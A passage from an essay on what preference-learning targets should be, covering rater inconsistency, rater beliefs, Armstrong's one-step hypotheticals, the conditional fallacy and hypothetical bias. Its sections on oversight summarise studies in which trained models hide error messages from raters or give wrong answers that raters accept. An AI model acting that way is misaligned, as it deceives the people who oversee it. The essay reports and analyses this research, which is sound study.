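The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's scores for how harmful various prompts are. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent in meaning, and in 16.7% of 281 comparisons on those pairs, the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, raters scored the first request 15 points higher, so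 some may have seen a real difference. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of 392 comparisons the rater scored it more than 15 points lower than the other.

The paper also reports an overall inconsistency rate of 36% for PluriHarms, which is too high because it counts every gap of 15 points or more. In about 106 of those 240 gaps, the rater gave the worse prompt the higher score, which matches the paper's own expectation.

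To see whether inconsistency affects the verdicts a developer would get, Ghafouri and colleagues use another measure. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculate

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the same rater's scores}}$$

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this gap as the change in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves contribute equally, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

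They also simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a prompt scores above 50 for harm. In the main text, they report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they instead report that the verdict flips for 17 prompts with only consistent raters and for 11 with only inconsistent ones, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

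The measure also penalises raters for drawing distinctions. Suppose two raters' scores vary equally overall. One gives three privacy prompts 90 each, and the other gives them 20, 55 and 90 because the prompts differ in severity. The second rater counts as less consistent. Prompts on one theme do differ; two about school records, for example, got average scores of 28 and 51. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from raters who condemn whole themes. Even a perfect measure of consistency would not show that the stricter raters are right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

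One defence of the usual practice is that a person who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a model of choice probabilities can represent that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that such a model does not distinguish weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that depend on irrelevant features such as the order of the options. Consistency tests also have a limitation, which is that they do not detect differences in how raters interpret a question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive both pass.

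### What the rater believes and sees

A rater with settled preferences can still give a misleading judgment, because people judge what they think happened. In an experiment from 2017, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a correct judgment about the wrong event. In simplified notation, let $v_i$ be how much the evaluator values feature $i$ of what the AI does, $f_i$ how far the feature is really present, and $b_i$ how far the evaluator believes it is. Then

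$$\text{approval} = \sum_i b_i v_i \qquad\qquad \text{true worth} = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

For "the hand grasps the ball", $b$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. A learner that knows what the evaluator believed can conclude that grasping the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is good.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show what happens when the learner ignores this difference. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, and training teaches it to do so if the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log. They also prove a result about policies that look best without being best, assuming the log depends only on what happened. Compared with a truly best policy that looks worse, such a policy makes the rater overestimate it more, sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated,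 or both. It might sacrifice performance by printing long logs that the user doesn't want, for instance.

Knowing the rater's beliefs exactly would not always fix this. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. Taking the rater's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of four toy experiments where standard training failed, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck.

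Raters also have beliefs about what an AI will do next. For example, a route along a cliff edge is quicker than a detour, but only a skilled driver should take it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. Some participants watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal.

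Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference between groups) to 1 (complete separation). The group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from the other two. Of the 259 people recruited, the analysis included 46 per group, and attention checks accounted for most of the exclusions. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so a developer can't avoid this influence by keeping only the answers that raters feel sure about.

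Whether a preference for the cautious drive is right depends on how good the car will be after training. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues found that an agent with perfect control earned 7.9 points when the simulated rater knew about that control, and 3.5 when the rater assumed that half the agent's moves would be random. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best agent, and say that raters may lack the knowledge to form it. They advise showing raters a representative sample of the agent's behaviour first; a selective sample would manipulate them.

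Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose that raters also consider what the AI could have done instead. For example, a rater comparing two unfinished solutions to a maths problem prefers the one that seems more likely to work. Kim and colleagues therefore interpret a preference as a comparison of regret, measured at each step against the best the AI could have achieved from there. They cite psychological research on imagined alternatives and report better results on mathematics and preference benchmarks. These results show that the assumption is useful for training, but not that raters think this way. If they do, a recorded judgment depends on alternatives that the rater imagined but didn't record.

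### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes answers more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. This task used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of similar arguments. Thirty-five raters had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

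| Before and after RLHF | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote.

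Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut each passage to about a tenth of its length, which left the model without enough information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

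The original team replied that limited information is a realistic part of the design. The rerun still makes the experiment poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. But the rerun covers only one of the three set-ups and doesn't repeat the human study, so the measurements of raters stand. Raters who could read the passage accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another, and a record of their approvals would contain those errors.

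Other evidence covers only half of the question. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by an average of 25% after RLHF, but most of the drop came from the initial fine-tuning, before the model was trained on any preferences. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes a model trained on simulated audience feedback to write sales texts. Real people preferred its texts to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but these comparisons measured appeal, not accuracy.

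### Whether correcting a record requires hypothetical responses

A developer who calls the vote for B a mistake needs a standard that the vote fails. The obvious standard is what the rater would have said after looking for the study, which is a hypothetical response. If no other standard is available, anyone who corrects a recorded judgment is already including hypothetical responses in the target.

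Identifying missing opinions also seems to require hypothetical responses. In their formal framework, Ghafouri and colleagues expect a person with a genuine preference to give the same answer when the question is repeated on another day or reworded. In most preference datasets, each rater answers a question only once, so anyone who calls a single rating a non-attitude is making a claim about answers the rater never gave.

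Appealing to the facts instead isn't enough, because the study's nonexistence shows only that the rater had a false belief. A rater who knew the study was invented and still preferred B for its thoroughness would have made no mistake, at least about their own preferences. To say that our rater did make one, we have to assume that they would have voted differently if they had known the truth. Lang and Forré's method relies on a similar assumption. It transfers the evaluator's approval from the hovering hand to grasping, and so assigns the hovering hand a verdict that the evaluator never gave.

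A better reply is to collect another judgment. If the rater spends an hour in the library and then votes for A, both votes go into the record, and the developer can define a mistake as a recorded judgment that conflicts with one made under better conditions. This is roughly how Wen and colleagues identified errors in the question task, using an answer key from three to five people who had no time limit. The developer still needs a rule about which conditions are better, but so does anyone with a hypothetical target. For cases that somebody has judged again, this reply works without hypothetical responses.

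The proposed definition of a mistake has the same weakness as an open record, because nobody reviews most cases. If two equally hurried raters vote for B for the same reason and the developer pays only one of them to check, only that rater made a mistake under this definition. Saying that both did requires a claim about what a second review would have found.

Some judgments can't be collected on any budget. Asking a second time can change the person, which is why Wen and colleagues let each rater see a question only once. A participant who has watched the car crash video can't report the preference they would have had without it. Dandekar and colleagues could compare groups and learn that the videos shifted preferences on average, but asking a participant more questions wouldn't reveal whether the video changed that person's answer. Raters also die, and if they change their minds for unrelated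 reasons, a new answer reflects what they think now.

In other cases, nobody can be in a good enough position to judge. If the assistant discarded the error messages and left no other trace, a later rater has nothing to inspect. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which a person may be unable to assess even when they can see every line. Teaching that person enough mathematics might help, but the more the developer has to teach them, the closer their judgment comes to an idealised response.

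Hypothetical responses correct mistakes better than they supply missing opinions. Even with more time, the rater of "Hello" would have no reason to settle on 10 or 100, so the hypothetical answer would be as arbitrary as the recorded ones. The rater of the reply about Kanye West might settle on "balanced" or "evasive" depending on which thought came first. In such cases, a developer who wants a verdict has to base it on something other than the rater's opinion.

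## What a person would say if asked one question

The rater who scored the reply to "Hello" probably had no opinion to record. More often, people have opinions that go unrecorded because they are thinking about something else. Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from this observation. Someone who is explaining an idea isn't thinking about personal safety, politics or music, but would have something to say about each if a friend brought it up. Armstrong borrows a comparison to translators from Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment. Translators know a great deal that they can't reach by introspection and can use only when they have a word or sentence in front of them.

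Counting these judgments is the smallest possible step beyond the record, since the only change is that somebody asks a question.

### Armstrong's set-up

A person thinking about something uses a mental model $M$, whose properties can take different values. In Armstrong's example, someone is gossiping about four friends, and the properties include who is sleeping with whom and what the others believe about it. A set of states $S$ fixes some properties and leaves the rest open. For example, "X is sleeping with Y, but A thinks Y is sleeping with Z" leaves open what Z believes. A function $g$ connects the model to reality by mapping $S$ to the set of possible worlds it describes.

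The person then compares two sets of states. Write $d(S,T)$ for how much better $S$ seems than $T$, with a negative number if $T$ seems better, so that

$$d(S,T) = -d(T,S)$$

Someone who values honesty might think the situation above is worse than an otherwise identical one in which A knows the truth. The comparison is partial because the person may have compared only these two sets of states. Armstrong concedes that the size of $d$, the intensity of the preference, is hard to define.

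Now let $Q$ be the set of short interventions that could happen during some period, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television. Each would lead the person to use some model and compare things within it, which gives a map

$$F: Q \to \{(M, d)\}$$

where $F(q)$ is the model and comparison that intervention $q$ would trigger. In the earlier notation, $F$ covers the part of $J_H$ where the asking conditions differ from $H$'s real life by a single question. The person doesn't have to reply, because Armstrong counts the thought and not the answer.

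The interventions and the period must both be short. Armstrong suggests a week rather than a single moment, because the person may be in no state to reflect at any given moment. The most useful restriction is that each intervention must also be the first in its period. By the time someone reaches the last question in a real survey of 1,000, the other 999 have tired, primed and perhaps persuaded them. In $F$, the same unaltered person answers each question in a separate hypothetical week.

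Armstrong imposes these restrictions to avoid modifying the person or giving the AI too much power to change the values it is supposed to reflect. If $Q$ included every sequence of five questions drawn from 1,000, there would be $10^{15}$ possible conversations, and an AI optimizing for a particular judgment could probably find one that led to it. With single questions, it would have only 1,000 options. It could still choose a loaded question, so a developer would also have to specify which short interventions belong in $Q$.

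Nobody can observe all of $F$. It has far too many entries, and because each question must come first in its period, a developer could see at most one entry per person per week. Armstrong would therefore have the AI estimate $F$, using the few answers people really give as evidence, and then estimate the person's preferences from the result.

Armstrong reserves the term "one-step hypotheticals" for questions about issues that are new to the person, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. Questions about familiar issues are "zero-step". Armstrong describes one-step hypotheticals as a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, since they concern what people would think if they faced a new problem but were no cleverer than they are now.

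Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another, especially on new issues. Two wordings of a question may bring to mind different mental models, or different comparisons within the same model, and the answer can also depend on the time of day and who is asking. A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that could have gone the other way. Armstrong replied "a bit of both" and added that the pattern of contradictions is itself informative.

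Another commenter pointed out that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. This doesn't break the rule that $d(S,T) = -d(T,S)$, because the rule only has to hold within one entry of $F$, and questions on two days are two interventions. It is harder to dismiss the commenter's remaining worry that, if people can overlook a condition as ordinary as the day when they formalise a choice of fruit, they will probably overlook others in harder cases.

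### The price of a violin

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines how $H$ would answer if asked, at various times and in various words, how much a small violin is worth. The hypothetical answers vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5. They depend on whether it is morning, midday or evening, and on whether the question mentions the true fact that the violin is handmade.

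A made-up example with the same mean has 20 questions. The eight asked in the morning get an average answer of 4, the eight asked around midday get 6, and the four asked in the evening get 7.5. At each time of day, half the questions include the word "handmade", which raises the average answer by 2.

| How to combine the answers | Value of the violin |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 20 | 5.50 |
| Equal weight for each time of day | 5.83 |
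| Evening answers only | 7.50 |
| Questions without "handmade" | 4.50 |
| Questions with "handmade" | 6.50 |

If the violin costs 5.70, an assistant that uses the plain mean doesn't buy it, and one that gives each time of day equal weight does, even though the two assistants agree about everything $H$ would say. The plain mean also depends on which questions are on the list. If the list had ten "handmade" questions for every one without the word, the plain mean would be about 6.3.

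Armstrong would settle this by looking at $H$'s meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. $H$ may regard the evening self as more representative, or may see the extra money for "handmade" as a passing warm feeling. Armstrong later built a procedure on this idea in *Research Agenda v0.9*. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure ties each partial preference to the mental model behind it, sorts preferences by level and combines them from the highest level down, revising itself after each level, until it has a utility function over whole histories of the world. So Armstrong uses first reactions as inputs for constructing a target. Using them directly as the target would be simpler but worse, because the violin would have twenty prices.

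Armstrong thinks that in practice an AI could ask $H$ one question about the violin, or perhaps two, before $H$'s attitude to it changed and "tainted" further answers. But the AI could also watch $H$ value other things. If $H$ is stingy every morning and generous towards anything handmade, the AI can correct for both. In the made-up figures, mornings lower an answer by 1.5 relative to the mean and "handmade" raises it by 1, so a morning answer of 5 to a "handmade" question corrects to 5.5. This recovers the mean from a single answer, but the AI still doesn't know whether the mean is the right number to aim for.

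A commenter on the example asked whether the later answers are really the tainted ones. People usually expect their opinions to improve with thought, so the first answer may be the distorted one. For example, the rater with two minutes voted for B as a first reaction, and checking improved on that vote.

The objection seems right about the drug question but less clearly right about the violin. Asking $H$ about the violin again might improve the answer by prompting $H$ to consider how often anyone will play it, but it might also make $H$ stick to the first number for the sake of consistency. A rule that accepts only first answers excludes both effects, so it protects the target from interference but keeps mistakes that $H$ would correct with a minute's thought.

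A single question can partly replace research by including the relevant facts. For example, a person can read "Answer B cites a study that doesn't exist. Which answer do you prefer?" in a few seconds and would presumably give the same verdict as after an hour of research. But whoever writes the question must already know that the study doesn't exist. One-step hypotheticals are therefore better for learning what people care about, given the facts, than for learning the facts.

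### When asking changes the answer

Suppose $H$ would love a surprise party on Saturday. If a friend asks "Would you like a surprise party on Saturday?", asking spoils the surprise, however short the question, and $H$ honestly answers that there isn't much point now. $F$ therefore contains a "no", even though $H$ wants the party when nobody has asked.

This is the conditional fallacy again, because asking the question changes the thing being defined. Robert Shope identified the mistake across many areas of philosophy in a 1978 article. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* illustrates it with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon that is green when alone but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If "red" means "would look red to normal observers in good light", the chameleon counts as red even when it is alone and green.

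Theories of what people ought to do have had the most trouble with a case about missing information. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, considers the view that people have a reason to do something if and only if they would be motivated to do it if fully informed and fully rational. Someone who lacks important information has a reason to go to the library, but a fully informed version of them would have nothing to look up and no wish to go. The view therefore implies that the uninformed person has no reason to go.

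The same mistake would count against Answer A, which advises the user to ask a pharmacist. A rater who knew everything about blood thinners would find that advice useless. So if the target is what fully informed raters prefer for themselves, the best answer leaves it out. But the user needs the advice because they aren't fully informed.

More modest conditions avoid this result. As Robertson notes, a person who knows only that ignorance will have bad consequences does want to go to the library. But they don't rule out every counterexample. Robertson's Emma has a brain condition that prevents her from reasoning soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it would cause endless pain to anyone who can already reason soundly. She clearly has a reason to take it, yet any version of Emma who could work this out would refuse. Robertson calls the case contrived, and it is. But the surprise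 party is an everyday case, and it requires no improvement in $H$.

Philosophers have run into the same problem with dispositions such as fragility. The earlier discussion of Kripke treated a hypothetical response as a disposition, but a thing can have a disposition and still not respond that way when tested. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting this. In Lewis's version, a sorcerer resolves to protect a fragile glass by casting a spell if it is ever struck, toughening it before it can break. The glass would not break if struck, but it is still fragile, because the sorcerer hasn't yet changed it and it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if testing it would make it vanish.

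The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. Martin described a machine that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire gets a current, though the wire was dead until the test.

Asking about a preference in order to measure it can remove the preference or create it. The wish for a surprise party disappears when somebody asks about it. The rater resembles the dead wire, because they had no view of the reply about Kanye West until a form required a score.

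Lewis repairs the account by considering what underlies the disposition. A fragile glass has some intrinsic property $B$, perhaps a certain molecular structure, that together with a blow would cause it to break. The glass counts as fragile if it would break when struck *while keeping* $B$. The sorcerer's glass passes this test, and a glass that becomes fragile only on impact fails it. For $H$, the test is what $H$ would judge if asked while whatever now underlies $H$'s preference stayed in place. This correctly implies that $H$ wants the party and that the rater with no view of the reply still has none.

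Touching a wire doesn't show whether it was already live or became live because of the touch. Similarly, a complete list of what $H$ would say doesn't show which preferences $H$ already had and which the question created. Armstrong's set-up has an advantage over a plain list of answers here because it refers to mental models. It also has an advantage with masked dispositions, which *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* lists beside finkish ones as a main reason why the simple account of dispositions is now widely rejected. A mask blocks a disposition's effect without changing the disposition, as packing material protects a glass. Politeness can mask a low opinion of a friend's poem, and counting $H$'s thoughts instead of $H$'s replies removes that mask. However, a developer then has to know what is going on in $H$'s mind.

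### Advice from an improved self

The best-known fix for the library case changes the question we ask the improved person. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) imagines A+, a version of an ordinary person A who has complete knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors in choosing means to ends. Railton asks A+ what A should want, if A+ were to end up in A's actual situation, rather than what A+ wants.

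Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. In the library case, A+ has no use for a library but recommends one to A.

Michael Smith's version, which Suikkanen describes, adds a case where the real person should not copy the improved one. A squash player who has just lost can't shake hands with the winner without flying into a rage and hitting her. A perfectly rational version of the player would shake hands calmly, but would advise the real player to walk away.

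Raters could use a simple form of this repair. If an expert comparing two versions of Answer A judges which would be better for somebody who knows nothing about warfarin, the expert will keep the sentence about the pharmacist. The repair also works for the party. Asking "Suppose nobody had mentioned it. Would you have liked a surprise party?" would spoil the surprise in the hypothetical week, but the person's answer would still be right for the real week, when nobody asks.

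Railton saw a remaining weakness. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with being A+, so the improvement may disturb what it was meant to measure. Railton compares this to interference from a measuring instrument and notes that even ordinary reflection on preferences can alter them. This is one reason it matters that Railton grounds an objective interest in facts about the person and their circumstances. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The recommendation is a sign of the interest but doesn't create it. Lewis also looks past the reaction to what underlies it, and a developer who follows them both would use hypothetical responses as evidence rather than as the target.

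Railton's double-barrelled question can still give the wrong answer. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reports a counterexample in which A's strongest desire is to die if A ever becomes stupider than before. A has suffered no decline, but A+ shares the desire, and returning to A's condition would be a catastrophic decline for A+, so A+ would want to die on arriving there. The post proposes two fixes. One ties the desire to A's level, so that it concerns becoming stupider than A. The other tells A+ to assume, for the sake of argument, that A's condition is and always has been A+'s own. Either gives the sensible verdict here, but somebody had to see the wrong verdict before devising each fix.

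Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticizes a different appeal to an ideal adviser, in which the adviser talks to the person. Kate Manne had proposed that people have a reason to do something only if they would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with them. Hyun imagines a Ms. Introvert, who gets terribly lonely without company but is exhausted for weeks by any conversation. She is lonely now and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But talking with the adviser would leave her too exhausted to want to call anyone, so Manne's proposal implies that she has no reason to.

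Manne had anticipated some cases like this and suggested considering shorter conversations. Someone about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but would already know after a full briefing. A conversation that stops at "that isn't what you think it is" leaves the person wanting to find out. Hyun accepts this reply for the petrol case but not for Ms. Introvert, because even the shortest conversation wears her out.

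Armstrong's restriction to short interventions is the same defence and has the same limit. It usually makes the disturbance smaller, but it can't guarantee that the disturbance is always small. Railton's adviser, A+, avoids this problem because A+ never speaks to A. In value learning, Armstrong's approach would have the AI target what Ms. Introvert would say in a chat, while Railton's would have it target what a well-informed observer who leaves her alone would want for her.

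Keeping the adviser separate also makes it unclear how far the advice may depart from the person's own reasoning. If a person's reasons depend on what they could conclude by thinking well from their existing motives, any improvement in their thinking stays connected to those motives. An adviser has a separate point of view, and features of it can end up in the advice, as they did with the wish to die. One could prevent this by accepting only advice that the person could in principle reach from their existing motives, but that brings back the main idea of the theory that the adviser was supposed to replace.

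The adviser's vast knowledge may itself be a problem. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that, with certain provisos, nobody can both predict their own action and rationally deliberate about whether to do it, so a fully rational being that knew everything is impossible. Robertson suggests in passing that an adviser may need only the relevant facts, and in the library case may need to know only that the person is ignorant. Baker's argument does not rule out such an adviser, which is also much easier for an AI to estimate.

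Even then, the estimate needs a basis. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Observers try to predict what David-Plus, a fully informed version of David, would advise him to do. If they predict this from David's present tastes, they can't allow for people who would love music but have never heard any. If they predict it from what David would enjoy once fully informed, it is unclear why that matters to the David who feels nothing for music now. Zhuang concludes that Railton's account can't explain how such facts give David a reason to go. A learner would face a more practical version of the problem because it would have plenty of evidence about David's present tastes but little about David-Plus.

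The repair is even harder to apply to groups. Suikkanen discusses Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Perfectly rational deliberators never settle disagreements by force, so they need no rule against it, and the theory doesn't imply that real people are wrong to do it, as they often do. The deliberators can't agree on a code for us instead, because only we can agree on how we are to live. Southwood tried having them agree on how they would live in our circumstances, but this gave them the wrong duties in their own world. If everyone there gives to charity, each needs to give only a moderate amount, while a code written for our world might require very little or a great deal.

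### Two wordings, opposite answers

None of these repairs removes contradictions between wordings. Suppose a rater compares Answers A and B for the first time. The rater would choose A with 30% probability if asked "Which answer is more helpful?" but with 80% probability if asked "Which answer would you rather rely on?" A developer can choose one wording, average over both, or leave the target undefined for this pair.

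Averaging the rater's responses to the two wordings favors A, with 55%. Suppose we add a third wording, "Which answer tells you more?", under which the rater would choose A only 10% of the time. The average for A falls to 40%, and the verdict changes to B.

| Rule | Two wordings | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Use "more helpful" | B | B |
| Use "rather rely on" | A | A |
| Average with equal weights | A (55%) | B (60%) |
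| Give a verdict only if every wording favours it | None | None |

Unequal weights don't solve the problem. With two wordings, if "rather rely on" gets weight $w$ and "more helpful" gets the rest, the average favours A when

$$0.3(1-w) + 0.8w > 0.5$$

which means when $w$ is above 0.4. The rater's answers contain nothing that says whether it should be. One could weight each wording by how often people use it in everyday life, but then the right answer about ibuprofen would depend on fashions in speech. Averaging makes more sense for the violin, where the answers are amounts of money and being off by a little costs little. In the drug case, it splits the difference between two questions that are about different things.

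The conditional fallacy provides part of the reason for choosing one wording over another. A wording is a bad test if it changes the preference it asks about, as the direct question about the surprise party does. But a wording can change the person in other ways and still be a good test. "Answer B cites a study that doesn't exist" is useful because it changes what the rater believes. The developer wants a wording that corrects the rater's beliefs about the answers without changing what the rater cares about. "Handmade" is a difficult case because it gives $H$ a true fact about the violin but may also make the violin more appealing for reasons that have little to do with what $H$ values in violins.

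*Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel, 2001) describes Connie Rosati's test for such cases. Rosati holds that hypothetical conditions determine what is good for someone only if that person, thinking it over in the best conditions people can normally get, would care about the reactions those hypothetical conditions produce. So the developer could tell $H$ about the pattern and ask which price should count. $H$ might say that craftsmanship matters and sellers' adjectives don't, in which case a photograph of the joints could replace the word.

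Asking $H$ which price should count is a good way to choose and will often work, but the answer can depend on how that question is worded too. "Should a seller's choice of words affect what you pay?" encourages a no, while "Should good craftsmanship affect what you pay?" encourages a yes. Asking $H$ to choose between those wordings moves the conflict up another level. This works if the answers start to agree as the questions become more general. If they don't, the developer has to decide, and in a procedure that works from the highest level down, as Armstrong's does, that decision influences everything below it.

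Leaving the target undefined avoids inventing a preference, but it gives up some of the coverage that made hypothetical responses attractive. Suikkanen objects to a similar gap in Gilbert Harman's moral theory, which rests on agreements that people have actually reached. People have reached no agreement about abortion, so the theory implies that abortion is neither right nor wrong.

The size of the gap depends on how much agreement the developer requires. Suppose each wording independently has a 10% chance of reversing the answer that $H$ would usually give. If five wordings must all agree, 59% of pairs get a verdict. With twenty wordings, only 12% do, so testing more wordings leaves less of the target defined. Requiring only 16 of the twenty to agree raises the share to 96%. Real reversals probably aren't independent and will cluster in pairs where $H$ is torn, which are the pairs that ought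 to stay undefined.

A gap is also less of a problem for an AI than for a moral theory, because the AI can often do something else. A short, accurate third reply with a link to a real study might beat both replies A and B under all three wordings, in which case it doesn't matter that neither A nor B beats the other. Railton makes a similar point about A+, who may find several sets of wants equally appealing for the person A. In Railton's view, this makes the person's good plural but not problematic.

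The three options suit different conflicts. When one wording contains a relevant fact that the other omits, the developer should choose the wording that includes it. When the answers are amounts that vary for reasons $H$ would not endorse, such as the time of day, the developer can average them. When the wordings are equally informative and $H$ still gives opposing answers, $H$ has no settled preference for a target to capture, and the developer should leave the pair undefined.

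## Predicting answers that were never given

Even when $H$ has a settled preference, a hypothetical target can guide training only if somebody can estimate what $H$ would say. The estimate can go wrong in two ways. People may say one thing about a described case and do another when they face it, and a model may mispredict what they would say. Write $\tilde{x}$ for a description of the case $x$, and $\hat{J}_H$ for a model's prediction of $H$'s judgment. If judgments are numbers, such as prices or ratings, then

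$$\hat{J}_H(\tilde{x}) - J_H(x) = \underbrace{\hat{J}_H(\tilde{x}) - J_H(\tilde{x})}_{\text{prediction gap}} + \underbrace{J_H(\tilde{x}) - J_H(x)}_{\text{description gap}}$$

Researchers can measure the description gap by putting people in the real situation. They can measure the prediction gap by hiding answers that people have given and testing how well a model predicts them. The two gaps can cancel out, so a prediction may match what someone does without matching what they would say.

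### Described choices and real ones

Economists have studied the description gap longest, because governments often value things like clean rivers by asking people what they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that asked for both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies, in which people overstated what they would pay for consumer goods by about 21% on average.

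If the ratio of stated price to actual payment is 1.35, someone who says a violin is worth 5.50 would pay about 4.07. An assistant could correct the average by dividing every stated price by 1.35, but it would still get many purchases wrong because the ratio varies so much between studies.

People's moral choices can also differ between described and real situations. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had 192 students rate ten trolley-style dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, each student came to a lab with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students rated the dilemmas and then read a description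 of the mouse experiment instead of taking part in it.

Of the students who read the description, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those in the lab didn't press it. These were different people, so the experiment can't identify anyone who would have said one thing and done the other, but it suggests that some would.

Students who favoured the greater good in the trolley dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, p = 0.03). In the lab, the association was weaker and not statistically significant (1.35, p = 0.41). Bostyn and colleagues' conclusion that answers to hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for real behaviour seems too strong. Their test statistics imply that the two odds ratios differ by only about 0.9 standard errors, so the data don't show that the trolley answers predicted one choice better than the other.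 Only about 30 students in the lab declined to press the button, which leaves little variation to predict. The students in the lab were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, so their choice was partly hypothetical too.

A follow-up with human targets found a clearer link. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 participants decided whether two people would get a real, painful shock or a third person would get it instead. Answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted the choices. Each participant chose twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. They hadn't necessarily changed their minds, because the second choice was a different case once somebody had already been shocked, even though the same description fit both.

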